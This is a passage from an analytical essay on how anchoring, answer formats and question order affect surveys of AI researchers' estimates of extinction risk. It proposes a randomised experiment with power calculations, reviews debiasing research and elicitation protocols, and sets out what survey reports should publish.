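That is almost the same as the general variant's mean. The three variants could still have differed, because a higher figure for loss of control and a lower one for the next 100 years could cancel out. The shares in 2023 differed in this way.

The combined figures are more useful for comparing the two years. Weighting the 2023 shares by the number of answers gives

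$$\frac{1321 \times 47\% + 661 \times 51\% + 655 \times 41\%}{2637} \approx 46.5\%,$$

so the share who gave at least 10% rose by about 4.5 points. The standard error of that change is about 1.6 points if the two samples are independent and the mix of variants stayed the same. The rise is probably more than chance, but it is far less dramatic than the doubling of the general variant's median from 5% to 10%. It could reflect a change in opinion or in who chose to answer, since only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 took part.

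Other answers hardly changed. The share who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more rose from 70% to 72%, while the share with substantial or extreme concern about false information fell from 86% the year before to 83%. These answers suggest that researchers had not become twice as worried in fourteen months, as someone who saw only the extinction medians would think.

The 50% date for HLMI also moved, from 2047 to 2042. Portfolio reports only a combined date for the group given years and the group given probabilities. The five-year shift is less than a third of the gap between those two groups in 2023, so a modest change in how the forms were weighted could create or hide a trend of this size. The gap between all tasks and all occupations remained, at 56 years.

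### No high and low anchors yet

No study seems to have randomly given AI researchers a high or a low number before asking them for the probability of an AI catastrophe. ESPAI comes closest, with its random forms and wordings, but none of its published comparisons does this. The form with fixed years is about dates, the three extinction variants describe different events, and every respondent gets the same five boxes for the outcomes of HLMI.

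The experiment with an extra example of safety research doesn't show whether AI researchers are less easily anchored than the public. A random half of the 2023 respondents also read about reducing bias in AI models, and this made no noticeable difference to how highly they prioritised safety research. But the example contained no number, and respondents answered on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more" rather than giving a quantity. They therefore had no figure to adjust from, unlike a person who starts at "2%" and stops too soon, at 4%.

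Researchers may resist anchors better than the public because they use probabilities at work, and some have defended their published views on AI risk against critics. At the Harvard event, people who knew the subject well changed their answers less than those who knew little, though they had also heard more of the arguments before. But estate agents work with prices, and their anchoring index was still above 0.4.

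Researchers may also respond more than the public to one kind of anchor, a number presented as the typical researcher's answer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much" while only 10% answered "a lot". If people think their views are typical of their field, they have a good reason to adjust their answer toward what they take to be the field's usual one. A researcher who reads that the median researcher said 5% may feel that an answer of 40% now needs explaining, because the 5% comes from her colleagues rather than from strangers, as it would for a member of the public.

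## How can a survey measure or reduce these effects?

A single experiment could separate most of the influences on estimates of AI catastrophe. It would put the general variant of the direct extinction question to a large sample of AI researchers and vary three things at random:

- the examples above the question (none, five rare events such as dying from lightning, or five common ones such as rolling a five on a die)
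- the answer format (a box for a percentage, or a box after the words "1 in")
- the position of the question (before or after the five-outcome question)

This makes 12 versions (3 × 2 × 2). The examples match the answer format, with percentages above one box and odds above the other. Unlike in the XPT's public survey, the format and the examples vary independently, and nobody answers the extinction question twice.

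Let $y$ be 1 for a respondent who answers 10% or more and 0 for anyone else. $L$ and $H$ are 1 for people who see the rare (low) or common (high) examples, $O$ is 1 for the "1 in X" format, and $F$ is 1 if the extinction question comes first. All four are otherwise 0. We can then estimate

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 H + \beta_3 O + \beta_4 LO + \beta_5 HO + \beta_6 F + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that differs between people. Lergetporer and colleagues analysed their German survey with a similar model, which crossed the anchors with a second random treatment. Each coefficient is a difference between shares of respondents and answers its own question:

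| Coefficient | Comparison | Question |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_1$ | Rare examples and none, with percentages | Do rare events lower the answers? |
| $\beta_2$ | Common examples and none, with percentages | Do common events raise them? |
| $\beta_3$ | "1 in X" and percentages, without examples | Does the format matter by itself? |
| $\beta_4$, $\beta_5$ | Effect of the examples in each format | Do examples have more influence with one format? |
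| $\beta_6$ | Extinction question first and second | Does the five-outcome question change the next answer? |

People who get the "1 in X" box second have just typed five percentages, so they may think of a percentage and convert it to "1 in X". The effect of the format should therefore be clearest when the extinction question comes first. We could check this by estimating $\beta_3$ separately for each order.

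The share answering 10% or more would stay the same if rare examples led many people to answer 0.01% instead of 3%. The analysis should therefore also compare the shares answering at least 1% and at least 0.1%, which are round numbers in both formats (1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000). With several comparisons, one may look significant by chance, so the researchers should choose the main one in advance. Grace and colleagues preregistered their 2023 survey and its analysis and could do the same here.

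Someone who means 5% may type 5 in the "1 in X" box, which the survey would record as 1 in 5, or 20%. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people talk aloud as they take the survey, and a few such interviews would show whether this mistake is common.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose one version lowers the share answering 10% or more from 47% to 41%, the same gap that ESPAI found between the general and 100-year variants. We want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size (the *power* of the test) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is

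$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.47 \times 0.53 + 0.41 \times 0.59)}{(0.47 - 0.41)^2} \approx 1{,}070.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the gap in the denominator is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many people.

ESPAI's comparison had 1,321 people in one group and 655 in the other, which is about as informative as two groups of 876 each. It had roughly a 72% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points. The table shows the smallest gap that each survey could have detected with 80% power if all its respondents had answered the extinction question in two or three equal groups. AI Impacts gives the sizes of the ESPAI rounds.

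| Survey | People | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 15 points | 18 points |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 10 points | 13 points |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 5 points | 6 points |
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 | 7 points | 9 points |
| XPT forecasters | 169 | 21 points | 26 points |

The crossed experiment has six combinations of examples and format. Putting 1,070 people in each would take 6,420 people, more than twice the largest ESPAI round. Half as many, 3,210, would be enough to compare the three sets of examples if we pooled the two formats. But pooling gives an average effect, which could be misleading if examples matter only with the "1 in X" box. Detecting a 6-point difference between the effects in the two formats would take about 12,840 people.

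Even 3,210 AI researchers would be hard to recruit. At the 2023 response rate of 15%, the team would need 21,400 working email addresses, but it had 18,459. At that year's reward of $50 per respondent, payments could reach about $160,000.

Much smaller groups would be enough to find out whether AI researchers react to examples and odds as strongly as the public did in the XPT survey. If half of those who now answer 10% or more instead answered below 10%, the share would fall from 47% to 23.5%, and about 61 people per group would give 80% power to detect the change. AI Impacts could run this test the way it tested whether payment raised the response rate to its 2023 survey. According to its page on that survey, it first sent the survey to two random groups of 1,003 addresses each. At a 15% response rate, groups of that size would provide about 150 people each. A pilot could ask one group for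 percentages without examples and the other for "1 in X" odds with examples of rare events. The full experiment would be worth running mainly if the pilot found a large difference.

### Reasons why the number is wrong

Measuring an influence is useful, but a survey would ideally avoid it. The most promising evidence comes from Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German mechanics and car dealers and asked what it was worth, mentioning that he had thought about 2,800 or 5,000 marks. He told half of them that a friend considered his figure too low (or too high), and asked what argued against it. These were their average valuations in marks:

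| | No reasons requested | Reasons against the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Heard 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| Heard 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |
| Anchoring index (from averages) | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Thinking of counterarguments seems to have removed two-thirds of the effect, but there were only 15 experts in each group, and the reduction was barely statistically significant. The experimenter also mentioned his friend's opinion only to the experts he asked for reasons. Hearing that a customer's friend finds 5,000 marks too high gives an expert some evidence for a lower price, even if he can't think of any reasons himself.

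The second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues avoided this problem and is closer to a survey about AI. They asked 31 students to estimate the probabilities that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run in it. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, figures described as random. Some then listed three arguments for the event, others listed three against it, and the rest listed none.

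Estimates were 0.65 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one, and 0.97 standard deviations higher from students who argued for the event than from those who argued against it. But listing arguments did not significantly change the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates, so it added a second influence without clearly removing the anchor's effect.

Asking people to consider the opposite is a risky remedy in a survey about AI catastrophe. If everyone lists three reasons why AI won't cause extinction, even people who have seen no anchor will probably lower their estimates. The request would help only if the researchers knew which way an anchor had pulled each person. An example of 5% may raise the answer of someone who believes 0.1% and lower that of someone who believes 40%, so the same request wouldn't suit both. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge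 that considering the opposite can distort an already accurate judgment.

An earlier study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, which Mussweiler and colleagues describe, suggests that giving a reason reduces anchoring only if the reason contradicts the anchor. People compared the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The number had no significant effect on people who then gave a reason that contradicted it, but it still influenced those who gave a reason that fitted it or gave no reason.

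A survey could instead ask for one reason on each side, in random order. This wouldn't deliberately favour either direction, but people may find one side easier to argue. The car experts gave an average of 2.67 reasons why the high price was wrong and 1.33 why the low price was wrong. Researchers would need a comparison group that isn't asked for reasons to measure how much the request itself changes the answers.

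### Warnings and rewards

Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to work. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and others in which anchors influenced people who had learned about the effect and its direction just as much as people who hadn't. Offering a prize for the best estimate didn't help either. The review *Magic of Figures* also concludes that financial incentives and information about anchoring usually fail to protect people from it.

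A warning about example values leaves them in the survey and relies on respondents to correct for their influence. Correcting well requires knowing how far the examples moved an answer, which people can rarely tell. Some respondents may correct for an influence that was never there. For example, a respondent who always believed 5% might write 15% after being warned that the examples could make her answer too low.

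Motivation may reduce anchoring when people can work out the right answer. Mussweiler and colleagues think this explains why an older study by Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found less anchoring among people who expected others to evaluate them. Participants in that study chose between compound events whose probabilities they could calculate. For AI catastrophe, researchers have no correct answer to reward. They could pay respondents for predicting their colleagues' answers, but this would encourage respondents to move towards the figure they expect their colleagues to give.

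### Changing the numbers on the page

A survey could balance its examples by showing a very rare event next to a common one. This would follow the advice of *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay on the bias, which suggests that people who have seen one anchor briefly consider another that is clearly too far in the opposite direction. The essay gives no experiment to support it.

Any such pair still has a middle, and its position depends on the scale. Halfway between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 2 is about 25% if we average the two probabilities. If we average their logarithms, it is

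$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2}} \approx 0.00022,$$

or about 1 in 4,500. The list in the XPT's second public survey included a coin toss, and the median answer was still extremely low. Including a high example therefore doesn't guarantee moderate answers. Balanced examples replace one influence with another, and only a group without examples can show how large it is.

An empty answer box removes one influence, because it shows no ranges that respondents could take as a guide to normal answers. The percentage sign, respondents' earlier answers and any starting point they think of themselves can still influence them. An empty box is still the best default for a general survey, since most other formats have these influences too.

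A logarithmic scale solves a different problem. It gives the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as much space as the step from 1% to 10%, so people can easily choose a very small probability. But the designer has to decide where the scale starts:

| Range of the scale | Midpoint |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100%, ordinary | 50% |
| 1% to 100%, logarithmic | 10% |
| 0.01% to 100%, logarithmic | 1% |
| 0.0001% to 100%, logarithmic | 0.1% |

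A logarithmic scale replaces an ordinary slider's range and midpoint with its own. Someone who takes the middle of the scale as typical will answer 10% on one logarithmic scale and 0.1% on another. The longest of these scales also squeezes everything from 50% to 100% into about a twentieth of the line, which makes high answers as awkward to give as low ones are on an ordinary slider. No logarithmic scale can include zero. Survey designers could measure the midpoint's effect by randomly assigning respondents to scales with different starting points. If answers shifted with the midpoint, the scale would be strongly influencing them.

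Researchers can also ask the question in several ways and combine the results, as Grace and colleagues do for HLMI. The combined figure depends less on any one form of the question, but it still depends on which forms the researchers chose and how they weighted them. A survey that averaged a "1 in X" median of 0.001% with a percentage median of 5% would report about 2.5%, which might not represent the views of either group.

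### Asking for the extremes first

Two established protocols for expert judgment ask for a range before a best guess. In the usual form of one, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts privately write down the lowest and highest values they find plausible for an unknown quantity. They then give a median, which they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. A facilitator then helps them discuss their answers and agree on one distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion could reasonably hold.

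In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess. For quantities, they state how confident they are that their range contains the true value. They then see one another's answers, discuss the reasons and privately give new estimates, which a coordinator averages.

IDEA is easier to apply to extinction than SHELF because experts can directly give a lowest, highest and best probability. SHELF's medians and quartiles are better suited to quantities, such as the number of years until HLMI, than to a single event that either happens or doesn't.

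The developers of IDEA tested it on geopolitical questions in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, and found that estimates generally improved after discussion. Fewer studies have compared SHELF's results with known answers. A good result for a whole protocol doesn't show that asking for the extremes first helped, because discussion and averaging could explain it. In Block and Harper's experiments, people who wrote down their own best guess first gave ranges that contained the truth more often, which is some reason to doubt that starting with the extremes helps.

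Asking for the extremes first prevents a best guess from anchoring the range, but the lowest value, if it comes first, could pull the best guess down. A survey could randomise which extreme comes first and compare the best guesses. Experts are also influenced by seeing their colleagues' figures in the discussion stage, although they hear the reasons behind those figures too.

The order of separate questions involves a similar trade-off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers first asked 24 people for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then asked which earlier events would be informative about that risk. This order kept the list of events from influencing the extinction forecast, but the forecast could influence which events people thought of.

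### What a report should publish

Any question format can influence answers, so readers need enough detail to judge what may have affected the results, including at least the exact wording of the questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) has an appendix of more than 30 pages with its survey questions and another with the results for each one. Publishing the questions lets readers check the headline figures against them and catch errors like the one about expected shares in the original version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

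Reports should also print every answer option and explain how the answers were converted into numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists all seven ranges in its methods section, but its abstract gives the median estimate after the event as 70%. Respondents could choose only a range, and 70% is the midpoint of one.

The order of the questions matters as much as their wording. Grace and colleagues include a diagram of the survey's sections and the share of respondents who received each, but it omits some of the randomisation within sections. A complete account would list the questions in the order people saw them, with every example and number shown. It would also report the extinction results separately by which questions people had answered earlier, such as whether they had rated the eleven dangers.

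A survey report should show the results for each variant next to the combined figure. For the three extinction variants, Grace and colleagues report the number of answers, the mean, the median, the standard deviation and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). For the general variant, the median is 5% and the interquartile range is 19 points. These figures don't show whether the middle half of the answers runs from, say, 1% to 20% or 3% to 22%, which matters to readers who want to know how many researchers consider the risk very small.

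A report should publish the whole distribution of answers, including the share of people who answered exactly 0%, less than 1%, and each common round number. AI Impacts also publishes its anonymised data. Data-cleaning rules matter too, especially for low answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues changed entries such as "<20" to 20. Under the same rule, a researcher who typed "<1" because she thought the chance was one in a million would be recorded as answering 1%.
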